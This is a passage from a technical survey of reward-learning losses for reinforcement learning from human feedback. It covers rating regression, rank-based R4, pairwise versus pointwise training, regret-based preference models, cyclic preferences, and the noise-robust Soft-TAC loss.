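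If opponents are drawn at random from one pool, the problem disappears, because a higher return always means a better chance of beating a random opponent. Sun and colleagues' experiments come close to this, since both answers in a pair were random outputs of the same language model. The case is harder when an agent collects labels while it trains, because the pool of opponents changes. A clumsy landing wins early on, when most attempts crash, but loses later, when most succeed.

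The classification loss also fixes the additive constant in the scores, which pairwise losses leave undetermined. Half of all items win their comparisons, so training shifts the scores until the average predicted chance of winning is one half. For clips of equal length, this determines the constant in each step's reward, but its value does not depend on whether the annotator wants an episode to continue or end.

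### Regression on ratings

Ratings can show that both clips are bad, which a comparison cannot. Equal ratings express a tie and a large gap expresses a strong preference, without any special mechanism for either. The simplest loss for ratings is the squared error, (predicted return − rating)². It puts the reward on the same scale as the ratings, and with noisy labels it fits the average rating.

Rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats ratings as classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". As Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe it, the method rescales the predicted return to a number G between 0 and 1 and divides that range at boundaries B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on. The probability of class i is

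Q(i) = e^(−k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁)) / (sum of the same expression over all classes)

and the loss is −ln Q for the class that the person chose. The constant k controls how sharply the classes divide.

With three equal classes and k = 10, a return of 0.5 gives "neutral" a probability of 60%, while a return of 0.6 gives it 55%. The loss therefore pushes the returns of two neutral clips toward 0.5, even if one clip is slightly better. Kharyal and colleagues object that this erases real differences between clips with the same rating, and that someone has to choose the boundaries between classes.

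Their own method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. At each training step, it draws one trajectory from each of the n rating classes, computes the predicted returns, ranks them from 0 upwards and compares the ranks with the ratings:

loss = (1/n) × sum of (predicted rank − rating)²

In the paper's example, three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The errors are −1, 0 and 1, so the loss is 2/3. Swapping the ranks of the first and third trajectories reduces the loss to zero. A training step never includes two trajectories from the same class, so the model can still score them differently. Soft-TAC, the rank-agreement loss in the Sony AI study, also trains the model to order trajectories correctly, but it compares them in pairs.

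R4 uses smoothed ranks because ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the true ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the smoothed ranks in the paper's illustration are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. Less smoothing brings the smoothed ranks closer to the true ones.

The main theorem assumes that the person sorts trajectories into classes by their true return without error, that the model can express the person's reward, and that the ranks are exact. Under these conditions, the rewards that minimise the loss are exactly those that give every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. The person's true reward can fail to minimise the older rating loss, for instance when the true returns in a class lie away from its midpoint.

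A second version of the theorem allows smoothed ranks if each is off by less than a bound, which is 0.45 for three classes. Both versions describe the best rewards but do not establish whether training finds them. Neither version determines the scale of the reward or the order of trajectories within each class. When ratings are noisy, the loss fits each trajectory's average rating, so the classes stay in the right order as long as better trajectories receive higher ratings on average.

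Kharyal and colleagues first tested R4 on fixed datasets, with ratings that a program derived from the true reward. On three simulated robots, agents trained with R4 either learned faster or ended with higher returns than agents trained with the older rating loss. In six further tasks with feedback during training, they also compared R4 with three pairwise methods. R4 learned significantly faster than every other method in three tasks and reached significantly higher returns in four.

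The comparison with the pairwise methods does not isolate the effect of the loss, because R4 also had its own schedule for requesting feedback, its own way of selecting clips, and rating classes that changed during training. On the other hand, one rating counted as one comparison in the feedback budget, so the pairwise methods received feedback on twice as many clips.

Eight people then rated clips of Reacher, Hopper or both, with written guidance on what good behaviour looked like. They chose their own scales, which ranged from 4 to 12 classes, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. With 100 ratings per person, Hopper agents averaged a return of 1,410 when trained with R4 and 724 with the older rating loss. In Reacher, the averages were −28 with R4 and −45 with the older loss. Both differences were statistically significant, though each task had only six or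 seven raters. This is good evidence that R4 works better than the older rating loss, but the user study did not include a pairwise method.

### Pairwise or pointwise?

In this comparison, pointwise training fits each item's own rating, and pairwise training fits comparisons or differences. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) instead uses the terms for how many answers the model reads at once. Its "pointwise" model reads one answer at a time, even though it is trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and its "pairwise" model reads both answers together.

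It was long difficult to compare training on ratings fairly with training on comparisons, because most datasets contain only one or the other. Researchers can turn ratings into comparisons, but Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that Bradley–Terry models trained on the converted labels did poorly. Comparisons also contain finer distinctions than ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating on a five-point scale, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

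The 2024 HelpSteer2-Preference dataset added comparisons to answers that already had ratings. On RewardBench, a model trained by regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, compared with 91.5 for the plain Bradley–Terry loss and 92.7 for the scaled version. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss gave 93.7, and a further extrapolation step gave 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard at the time. The ratings and comparisons were not fully independent, since annotators rated both answers just before comparing them.

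Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) train on both preference labels and quality ratings. A single language model produces a representation of each answer, which feeds two outputs. One learns an overall score with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other learns ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity with squared error. The training loss is the sum of the two losses. The paper links them through the slope of the logistic function, which never exceeds 1/4, so an error in a score difference causes at most a quarter of that error in the predicted choice probability. Accurate scores therefore guarantee accurate preferences, but the reverse does not hold when the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

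With 40,000 comparisons and the 2-billion-parameter model, joint training raised the Bradley–Terry output's RewardBench score from 64.2 to 71.0. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rating output's score rose from 66.0 to 79.9. Each output learned from extra data that its baseline lacked, so these gains don't come from the form of the loss alone.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on the plain Bradley–Terry reward, that reward kept rising, but the model's score from an independent, larger reward model rose and then fell. With the joint reward, both kept rising. In a variant of the experiment with unfamiliar prompts, the ratings covered only answers already in the comparison data, so the benefit there came from richer labels and not from more answers. Zhang and colleagues measured quality with a reward model and had no people assess the policies.

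Theory explains why neither approach always wins. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study the case where numerical ratings are available for several answers to each prompt. Pointwise training fits the ratings themselves, and pairwise training fits differences between ratings of answers to the same prompt:

pointwise loss = (f(a) − rating of a)²

pairwise loss = ((f(a) − f(b)) − (rating of a − rating of b))²

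Suppose two answers to one prompt are rated 5 and 4, and two answers to another are rated 2 and 1, with the second pair lower only because its rater was stricter. The pairwise loss uses only the difference within each pair, which is 1 in both cases. A model trained with the pointwise loss must also fit the gap of 3 between the prompts, and if it cannot represent the gap's true cause, it will distort the scores of individual answers to fit it. Lee and colleagues prove that taking differences removes this error. They also construct a case in which pointwise training keeps choosing a worse answer however many prompts are used, while pairwise training almost certainly finds the best one.

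Taking differences discards information. If answers to the same prompt rarely differ in the feature that matters, few pairs are useful, but absolute ratings still allow comparisons across prompts. In a synthetic test with no shift between prompts, pointwise training made better choices than pairwise training whenever useful pairs were rare but present. As the shift grew, pairwise training overtook pointwise training.

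The researchers also fitted simple linear models to 800 prompts, using scores from three existing reward models as the ratings. Pairwise training was reliably better once each prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512, it reduced the loss from choosing a suboptimal answer by 10% to 24%, depending on which reward model supplied the scores. Human datasets usually have only a few answers per prompt, so this advantage may not carry over. The proofs concern numerical differences, so it remains open whether the same trade-off holds for binary choices and the Bradley–Terry loss. In early experiments by Christiano and colleagues with agents trained on Atari games, neither comparisons nor regression on returns was consistently better.

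### Which losses change the ordering?

The next table shows the best Δ for two clips that ten annotators compare with each other and with no other clip, assuming the model can give each clip any score.

| Loss | 6 of 10 agree | 9 of 10 agree | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.41 | 2.20 | no limit |
| Cross-entropy, labels smoothed to 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 2.20 |
| Probit | 0.25 | 1.28 | no limit |
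| Hinge with margin 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Classification | 0.81 | 4.39 | no limit |

For a single pair, every loss ranks the same clip first, and the losses differ only in scale. The rankings can differ when the model has to combine several considerations. Suppose six in ten annotators prefer a landing that saves one unit of fuel, and nine in ten prefer one that is one unit gentler. In a new pair, one landing is one unit gentler but uses two more units of fuel. Cross-entropy scores the gentler landing higher by 2.20 − 0.82 = 1.38, and probit scores it higher by 0.77. The hinge loss gives both features a weight of 1, so it scores the landing that saves fuel higher.

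Cross-entropy, its smoothed version and probit therefore differ mainly in scale and in how they treat unlikely labels, although they can also produce different orderings when many labels conflict. The robot-arm experiment found no reliable difference between the policies that resulted from the Plackett–Luce loss and those that resulted from breaking the same rankings into pairs.

Weighting the loss by strength of preference can reverse which behaviour the reward favours. Suppose the reward is speed multiplied by one learned coefficient. In nine pairs of clips, the annotator slightly prefers the clip that is one unit faster, and in a tenth pair, the annotator much prefers the clip that is six units slower. Plain cross-entropy gives a coefficient of 0.14, so the reward favours speed. If the loss counts the tenth pair three times because the preference is strong, the coefficient becomes negative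 and the agent learns to go slowly.

Ratings can also reverse an ordering, because regression fits the average rating, which can favour a different clip from the one most annotators prefer. If all ten annotators give clip A a 3, while six give clip B a 4 and four give it a 0, regression ranks A first, because A averages 3 and B averages 2.4. If the same annotators compare the clips, six choose B, and every pairwise loss in the table ranks B first.

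## Do people judge behaviour the way the loss assumes?

The losses described so far all score a clip by its return. But someone watching a van make a delivery may also care where the van ends up and whether it took the best route. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, a 2022 paper by Knox and others, proposes that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the agent's actions fell short of the best it could have done.

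### Total reward and regret

Knox's team calls the sum of rewards in a segment its partial return, because the segment is only part of a run. The standard loss applies the logistic function to the difference between two segments' partial returns.

Regret needs two more quantities. V*(s) is the highest average return an agent can obtain from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the highest it can obtain if its next action is a. For the best action the two are equal, and for any other action Q* is lower. The regret of a segment is the sum of these shortfalls, and the segment with less regret is more likely to win:

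regret = sum over the steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(regret of second − regret of first)))

If every action has a certain outcome, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

regret = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state))

Suppose a van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin it picks up, and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which ends the episode. It starts six moves away, so its best possible return is 44. In clip A, it makes three moves towards the destination. In clip B, it makes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up a coin on each.

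| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | 0 |
| Best return from the last state | 47 | 41 |
| Regret | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 | 44 − (0 + 41) = 3 |

If people compare partial returns, they choose B 95% of the time. If they compare regret, they choose A 95% of the time.

The two assumptions also treat luck differently. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return but the same regret as buying a losing one, because the decision was equally poor.

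The two formulas agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no randomness, so the dispute matters most for short clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids it by comparing whole trajectories, but this makes it harder to work out which steps led to the preference.

### The delivery experiment

Knox's team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them a delivery game with points expressed as dollars. Players drove a van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Each coin added $1 and each roadblock cost $1. Participants played on practice maps and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips.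 After excluding people who did poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Because the researchers had set the reward, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip. They fitted only the overall scale to people's choices. On held-out choices, the average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the partial return model gave them about 54%. Regret described the choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

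In a second analysis, of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. The start and end of a clip therefore influenced choices in a way that partial return cannot capture.

The researchers then learned rewards from the human choices under each assumption and computed the best policy for each reward. They called a policy near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model's average return was nearly always higher.

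Some features of the experiment helped the partial return model. The researchers collected extra pairs solely to improve its results, and without them its policies did worse than random driving. They also designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best moves were not, which makes regret hard to judge. But participants knew the exact reward, which annotators in real projects do not, and the task was a small grid with six reward features.

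The team also proved that unlimited regret-based labels determine which policies are optimal, a guarantee that labels based on partial return don't offer. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it was optimal, so the regret-based labels identify the best actions in every state.

### Fitting regret labels as if they were rewards

Under both assumptions, the model sums a number over the steps of each segment and applies the logistic function to the difference between the two sums. Fitting therefore finds whichever per-step number best explains the labels. If annotators judge by regret, this number is the advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Knox and colleagues examined what happens when engineers mistake the advantage for a reward and train an agent to maximise its total.

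If the learned advantages are exact, mistaking them for rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the highest possible total is zero and an agent achieves it only by taking a best action at every step. When outcomes are certain, the advantage is the true reward with potential-based shaping, using V* as the potential. Using advantages as rewards can also speed up learning, because the agent receives a negative reward immediately after a bad move. In 100 small tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from advantages than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the usual method works well even though it describes people's choices poorly.

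Errors in the learned advantages can cause serious problems, because labels on equally long clips do not determine a constant added to the advantage at every step. In the grid-world tests described earlier, that constant could make an agent circle forever or finish too soon if it maximised the sum of its learned advantages. It did not affect an agent that always took the action with the highest learned advantage.

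The two kinds of agent performed equally well once the researchers shifted the values so that the best action in every state scored zero. They don't recommend this correction in practice, because it could change the optimal policy if the annotators had actually judged by partial return.

The distinction also affects how to interpret reward models for chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, without counting the effect on later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because the chatbot should then maximise the total reward over the whole conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the effect on later turns, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct.

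### Estimating the best possible return

Learning a reward function from regret labels is circular, because regret depends on the best policy and the best policy depends on the reward being learned. Computing regret exactly would require solving the whole reinforcement learning problem again after every change to the reward.

In the delivery experiment, Knox's team estimated V* using policies prepared in advance. They generated random rewards, found the best policy for each, and recorded how much of each reward feature every policy would collect from each state. In the earlier van example, one policy might drive straight to the destination in 6 moves, while another collects 3 coins and arrives after 12. If coins are worth 1 point, these policies earn 44 and 41, so the estimate of V* is the higher of the two, 44. If the learned value of a coin rises to 4 points, they earn 44 and 50, and the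 estimate becomes 50 without any new training.

This estimate is too low if none of the prepared policies suits the current reward. Choosing suitable policies may be difficult in complex tasks, and the method as tested requires a linear reward. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the weights with the lowest loss instead of the final ones. They reply that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, began with the same circular problem and has since made great progress.

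Engineers can also avoid the problem by fitting a policy directly to the preference labels instead of learning a reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) does this with contrastive preference learning, a method from Hejna and colleagues that assumes people's choices are based on regret. The method removes the separate reinforcement learning stage, but with a learned reward, engineers can train a new policy if the environment changes.

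### Judging by what the agent can do

Annotators may not know the best possible behaviour. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, therefore assume that people add up the rewards in a clip and then estimate how well the agent they are watching would do afterwards. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to unfinished reasoning, which people judge partly by where they expect it to lead.

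Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that policies can also turn out worse when annotators assume perfect behaviour. For example, an annotator who imagines a perfect driver prefers a short road along a cliff to a longer road away from it. A car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly. They conclude that annotators should judge behaviour by what the agent will be able to do after training.

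In their simulations, the best policies usually came from labels based on beliefs close to this ideal. In their study with people, changing participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Two people who want the same outcome may therefore label the same clips differently if one expects the agent to be more competent.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, try to separate what people want from what they believe. In their model, people compare clips by the reward in each one plus the reward they expect afterwards, whether or not that expectation is accurate. Marklund and Van Roy show that an agent can infer the goals of people who choose this way, regardless of their beliefs.

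The main comparison in the delivery experiment cannot show which of these accounts is right. It shows that people considered what would happen after a clip, but the researchers calculated the future return only for the best possible driving.

### Changing how annotators judge

Engineers could ask people to judge in a way that fits the formula, rather than change the formula to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game.

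In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This would be impossible in most real projects, where nobody knows the reward. In the second, they taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them feedback on practice comparisons. They then repeated this training with new participants, who judged clips from a different game, one with a spaceship. In the third, they changed only the wording of the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

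The table shows the percentage of choices that matched each assumption, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers steered towards that assumption.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
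| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four changes towards partial return were statistically significant, but only the first two changes towards regret were. One reason may be that people already tended to judge by regret. In every control group, more choices matched regret than partial return, which supports the original delivery study. Fatigue may also have contributed in the different game, where participants trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return.

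Except in the first experiment, these results come from groups of only nine or ten participants, and the statistical tests counted each choice as a separate data point. In the rewording experiment, the researchers also excluded 33 of 60 participants for poor comprehension or inattention.

A follow-up added tunnels to the game that took the van to a random location. The researchers tried to steer one group towards decision quality and another towards outcomes, including luck. The share of matching choices fell from 65.9% to 61.2% in the first group and rose from 67.8% to 69.4% in the second, but neither change was significant.

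Better agreement with the formula usually led to better rewards. In most comparisons, rewards learned from the steered groups produced near-optimal policies more often than those from the control groups. The main exception was training people to use partial return in the original game. The researchers suspected that the data contained too few pairs in which one clip ended early. The partial return model needs such pairs to set the constant in the reward. Adding 50 synthetic comparisons of this kind made near-optimal policies more common.

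Participants trained on partial return in the original game also agreed less with the rule they had learned than those trained on regret, with average ratings of 4.2 and 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Training annotators to use partial return can make their labels fit the standard loss, but they would be applying a rule they only partly agree with.

### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

Partial return and regret both assume that a hidden reward explains people's choices. Assmus and colleagues keep this assumption in SP3O but never build a reward model. They ask several evaluators about each pair and invert the logistic function to convert the share of votes into an estimated difference in value. The training algorithm uses this estimate to make the actions in that segment more likely. In simulated robot control and language-model training, the method outperformed three others in most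 settings, and its advantage grew with the length of the task.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, drop the hidden reward altogether, because some preferences cannot come from any reward. Suppose someone prefers whichever robot behaviour is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Behaviour | Position | Speed | Stability |
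|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | worst | best | middle |
| C | middle | worst | best |

If a person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, no reward function can fit all three preferences, because it would have to score B above A, C above B, and A above C. Regret has the same problem, since it also gives each behaviour a single number. Majority votes can create such a cycle even when every voter's own preferences are consistent.

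Colaço Carr and colleagues replace the reward with a preference margin. This is a number for each pair of moments, positive if the person prefers the first and negative if they prefer the second. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it on average when random moments from the two are compared. In the example, an agent that always does A loses to one that always does B. If all the margins are equally large, an agent that spends a third of its time on each behaviour is optimal, because each behaviour beats one of the three, loses to another and ties with itself.

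Their algorithm scores each moment by how strongly the person would prefer it, on average, to moments from the agent's current behaviour. It uses these scores as a temporary reward, adjusts the policy and calculates new scores. Because the policy may cycle without settling, the final policy reproduces the average behaviour over all rounds. The researchers prove that an optimal policy needs to depend only on the current state, and that a computer can find one in polynomial time, as with ordinary rewards. Both results assume a finite task that meets a standard technical condition.

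The researchers tested the algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them up to 2,048 steps long, and concluded that it learned more efficiently than an earlier preference-based method. However, the preferences in 11 tasks came from ordinary rewards, and the researchers built cycles into the preferences in the other two. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn from cyclic preferences, but they do not measure how often people's judgements of behaviour form cycles.

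## What does a loss based on rank agreement do differently?

Cross-entropy loss depends on the size of each return difference Δ, even when its sign already agrees with the label. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which scores from −1 to 1 how closely a reward function's ordering of trajectory pairs matches a person's, depends only on the sign. Muslimani and colleagues introduced TAC in their 2025 paper to check reward functions that engineers had written by hand, then turned it into a training loss called Soft-TAC in the 2026 Sony AI study.

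### Counting pairs in the right order

To compute TAC, take every pair of trajectories that the person compared and calculate both returns. The pair is concordant if the trajectory the person preferred has the higher return, and discordant if it has the lower one. Let P be the number of concordant pairs and Q the number of discordant pairs. Let X be the number of pairs with equal returns in which the person had a preference, and Y the number of pairs with unequal returns that the person called a tie. Then

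TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

This is Kendall's tau-b, a statistic from 1945 for comparing rankings that may contain ties.

The 2025 paper gives an example with a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A gamble that ends in a safe trip 90% of the time and in a crash otherwise has an average return of 4. Ranked by return, the order is safe trip, gamble, parked, crash. Most people would rather stay parked than gamble, but would agree with the rest of the order. Of the six pairs, five are concordant and one is discordant, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the reward also gave equal returns to the two options in one of the concordant pairs, P would fall to 4 and X would rise to 1, so TAC would be 3/√30, or 0.55.

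Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1. Like accuracy, it gives every mistake the same weight. The single discordant pair in the example would lead the car to accept a one-in-ten risk of crashing, but it lowers TAC no more than a trivial error would.

Multiplying a reward by 10 leaves TAC unchanged, because no pair changes its order. TAC therefore gives no guidance on a reward's overall scale.

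A few trajectories can be enough to score a reward function if they are varied. In a small grid game about finding food and water, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions on 1,200 trajectories and on random samples of 12 that mixed poor, middling and good play. The average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.83, and it rose to 0.93 with samples of 25. Eleven practitioners also chose between pairs of reward functions for this game. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without TAC and 93% of the time with it.

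In the Sony AI study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander by hand to match one person's preferences. All of them saw the returns of both trajectories in every pair, and six also saw the TAC score after each change. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with TAC and 20% for the group without it (one-sided p = 0.042). Only a few people account for this difference, as four of the six participants with TAC and one of the five without it produced a reward whose agents landed on the pad more than half the time. The group with TAC also reported a lower workload, 2.8 against 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7 (p = 0.018). Both groups needed many tuning attempts, on average 44 with TAC and 50 without, which led the researchers to learn the weights automatically.

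### From a count to a training loss

Gradient descent cannot maximise TAC directly. A small change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order, so TAC has no slope to follow, and when a pair does change order, TAC jumps. Soft-TAC replaces the jump with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1:

Soft-TAC loss = average over all pairs of [1 − y·tanh(αΔ)]

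The label y is 1 if the annotator chose the first trajectory and −1 if they chose the second. The constant α sets how steep the curve is. As α grows, the loss approaches 0 for each correctly ordered pair and 2 for each wrongly ordered pair, and the overall loss approaches 1 − TAC. The proof assumes there are no ties. With the tie in the car example, the smoothed score would approach 3/6, or 0.50, instead of 0.55. This difference hardly matters in practice, because two learned returns are almost never exactly equal.

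Muslimani and colleagues took the idea of smoothing Kendall's statistic with tanh from a 2023 method for classifying images. *DT²* (2026) uses a similar loss to train digital twins, simulated copies of a real system, to rank policies correctly. It applies tanh to the true difference between two policies as well as to the estimated one, so pairs of nearly equal policies have little effect on the loss. Soft-TAC uses only a label of 1 or −1, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

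Soft-TAC is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model, because tanh is a stretched logistic function: tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1. Suppose the annotator chose the first trajectory. With α = 1, the value in all of Muslimani and colleagues' experiments, the loss becomes

1 − tanh(Δ) = 2 × (1 − σ(2Δ))

The Soft-TAC loss is twice the probability that a Bradley–Terry model would give to the wrong answer if every return were doubled. It therefore never exceeds 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

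The table compares the two losses for a pair in which the annotator chose the first trajectory. The pull is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to Δ.

| Δ | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy pull | Soft-TAC loss | Soft-TAC pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
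| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.0002 |

Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on pairs that the model misorders by a wide margin. Soft-TAC produces the largest gradients on pairs that the model scores almost equally, and very small ones on pairs with a wide margin in either direction. This is the right behaviour when a badly misordered pair is mislabelled, but if the label is correct, the model may never correct its mistake.

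Long clips easily produce wide margins. In the Hopper experiment, the reward network gives each step a value between −1 and 1, and clips last up to 200 steps. If one of two 200-step clips averages 0.015 more reward per step than the other, Δ is 3 and the pull drops to 1% of its maximum.

With a linear reward, α and the weights affect the loss only through their product. A weight of 0.5 with α = 10 gives the same loss as a weight of 5 with α = 1. Changing α therefore changes how large the weights have to be to reach a given loss, but not which orderings the model can represent.

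### What the theorems guarantee

Muslimani and colleagues prove two theorems about Soft-TAC, one about which rewards minimise the loss and one about wrong labels. Both hold in the limit as α goes to infinity, where the loss counts wrongly ordered pairs.

The theorem on solutions assumes that every label is correct and that the reward model can represent at least one reward that orders all the training pairs correctly. Under these conditions, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that order every training pair correctly. These rewards all have the same loss, even though they may rank new trajectories differently and lead to different policies.

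Cross-entropy has a similar guarantee, since it also approaches its minimum of zero only if every pair is in the right order. Soft-TAC's guarantee also doesn't strictly hold at α = 1. Suppose one reward orders three pairs correctly, each with a Δ of 0.1, and another has a Δ of 3 on two of the pairs but gets the third wrong by 0.1. At α = 1 their average losses are 0.90 and 0.37, so the reward with the mistake has the lower loss, unless the weights are free to grow and scale up the first reward. At α = 100 the losses are 0 and 0.67, so the correct reward does.

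The theorem on noise builds on a result by Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. They call a loss symmetric if its values for all the possible labels of an item add up to a constant. For Soft-TAC, the loss is 1 − tanh(αΔ) with one label and 1 + tanh(αΔ) with the other, so the sum is always 2. Now suppose a fraction η of labels is flipped at random, and call the loss with the correct label L. The average loss with noisy labels is

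(1 − η)·L + η·(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)·L

With 20% of labels flipped, this equals 0.4 + 0.6L. The noise adds a constant to the loss and scales it down, but the reward with the lowest clean loss still has the lowest noisy loss as long as η is below one half. Cross-entropy lacks this property because its losses for the two possible labels add up to 1.39 at Δ = 0 and 5.01 at Δ = 5, so random flips penalise large differences.

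The theorem holds even if people make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, as long as every pair's error rate η is below one half. Each pair's clean loss is weighted by 1 − 2η, so a pair with a 10% error rate has a weight of 0.8, and a pair with a 45% error rate has a weight of 0.1. If no reward can fit all the clean labels, these weights may change which reward is best. If some reward fits them all, its loss is zero on every pair, and no weighting can make another reward better. The theorem therefore requires a reward that fits every clean label. It also requires α to go to infinity, because at α = 1 even a correctly ordered pair with Δ = 1 has a loss of 0.24.

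Ghosh and colleagues give a weaker guarantee when the lowest clean loss is not zero. If that loss is ρ and no pair has an error rate above η, the reward learned from noisy labels has a clean loss of at most ρ/(1 − 2η). With ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.4, the bound is 0.5. In the limit of large α, the best reward then misorders 5% of pairs, but the learned reward could misorder up to 25%.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend Soft-TAC both for labelling mistakes and for preferences that the model cannot fit because they depend on something outside its features. The theorem covers only the mistakes, because it assumes that the model can fit every correct label. In Lunar Lander, the best reward they learned had a TAC of 0.88, so it disagreed with the labels on about 6% of pairs, and the theorem applies only if those labels were mistakes.

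When annotators err at the rates that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, cross-entropy can also recover the size of the true return differences, which Soft-TAC cannot do. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that symmetric losses preserve the order of rewards but not their magnitudes.

### One wrong label among five

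Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the difference with five items whose single feature has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The reward is a weight w times the feature. Four labels compare neighbouring items and correctly favour the higher value. The fifth wrongly favours the item with value 2 over the item with value 4. The researchers updated w after each label and went through the five labels 40 times. With Soft-TAC, w rose steadily to about 2.3. With cross-entropy, it rose only a little, because the wrong label kept undoing the increases from the other four.

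They report how the weights moved but do not work out where each loss has its minimum, so the calculation that follows is not theirs. For cross-entropy, the total loss is

4·ln(1 + e^(−w)) + ln(1 + e^(2w))

At the minimum, the pull of the four correct labels equals the pull of the wrong one:

4 / (1 + e^w) = 2 / (1 + e^(−2w))

The loss is lowest at w ≈ 0.53. At that value, each correct label pulls with a strength of 0.37, and the wrong label pulls in the opposite direction with a strength of 1.48. The researchers measured 0.3 to 0.4 for the correct labels and about 1.5 for the wrong one, so w was already close to the minimum in their run. They describe the updates as unstable, but the weight stayed small because that is where the loss is lowest.

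For Soft-TAC, the total loss is

4·(1 − tanh(w)) + (1 + tanh(2w))

This loss keeps falling as w grows, approaching the loss from one wrong pair, which is 2, so no finite w minimises it. At w = 2.3 the loss is 2.08. With more training w would have kept rising, so the weight of 2.3 reflects when the training stopped.

Both weights are positive, so both put the five items in the same order, agree with four of the five labels and have a TAC of 0.6. An agent trained on either reward alone would have the same optimal policy. In this example, the wrong label reduces the scale of the cross-entropy reward but does not change its ordering. The difference in scale would affect behaviour only if the reward also contained terms of fixed size, as it does in the racing experiments.

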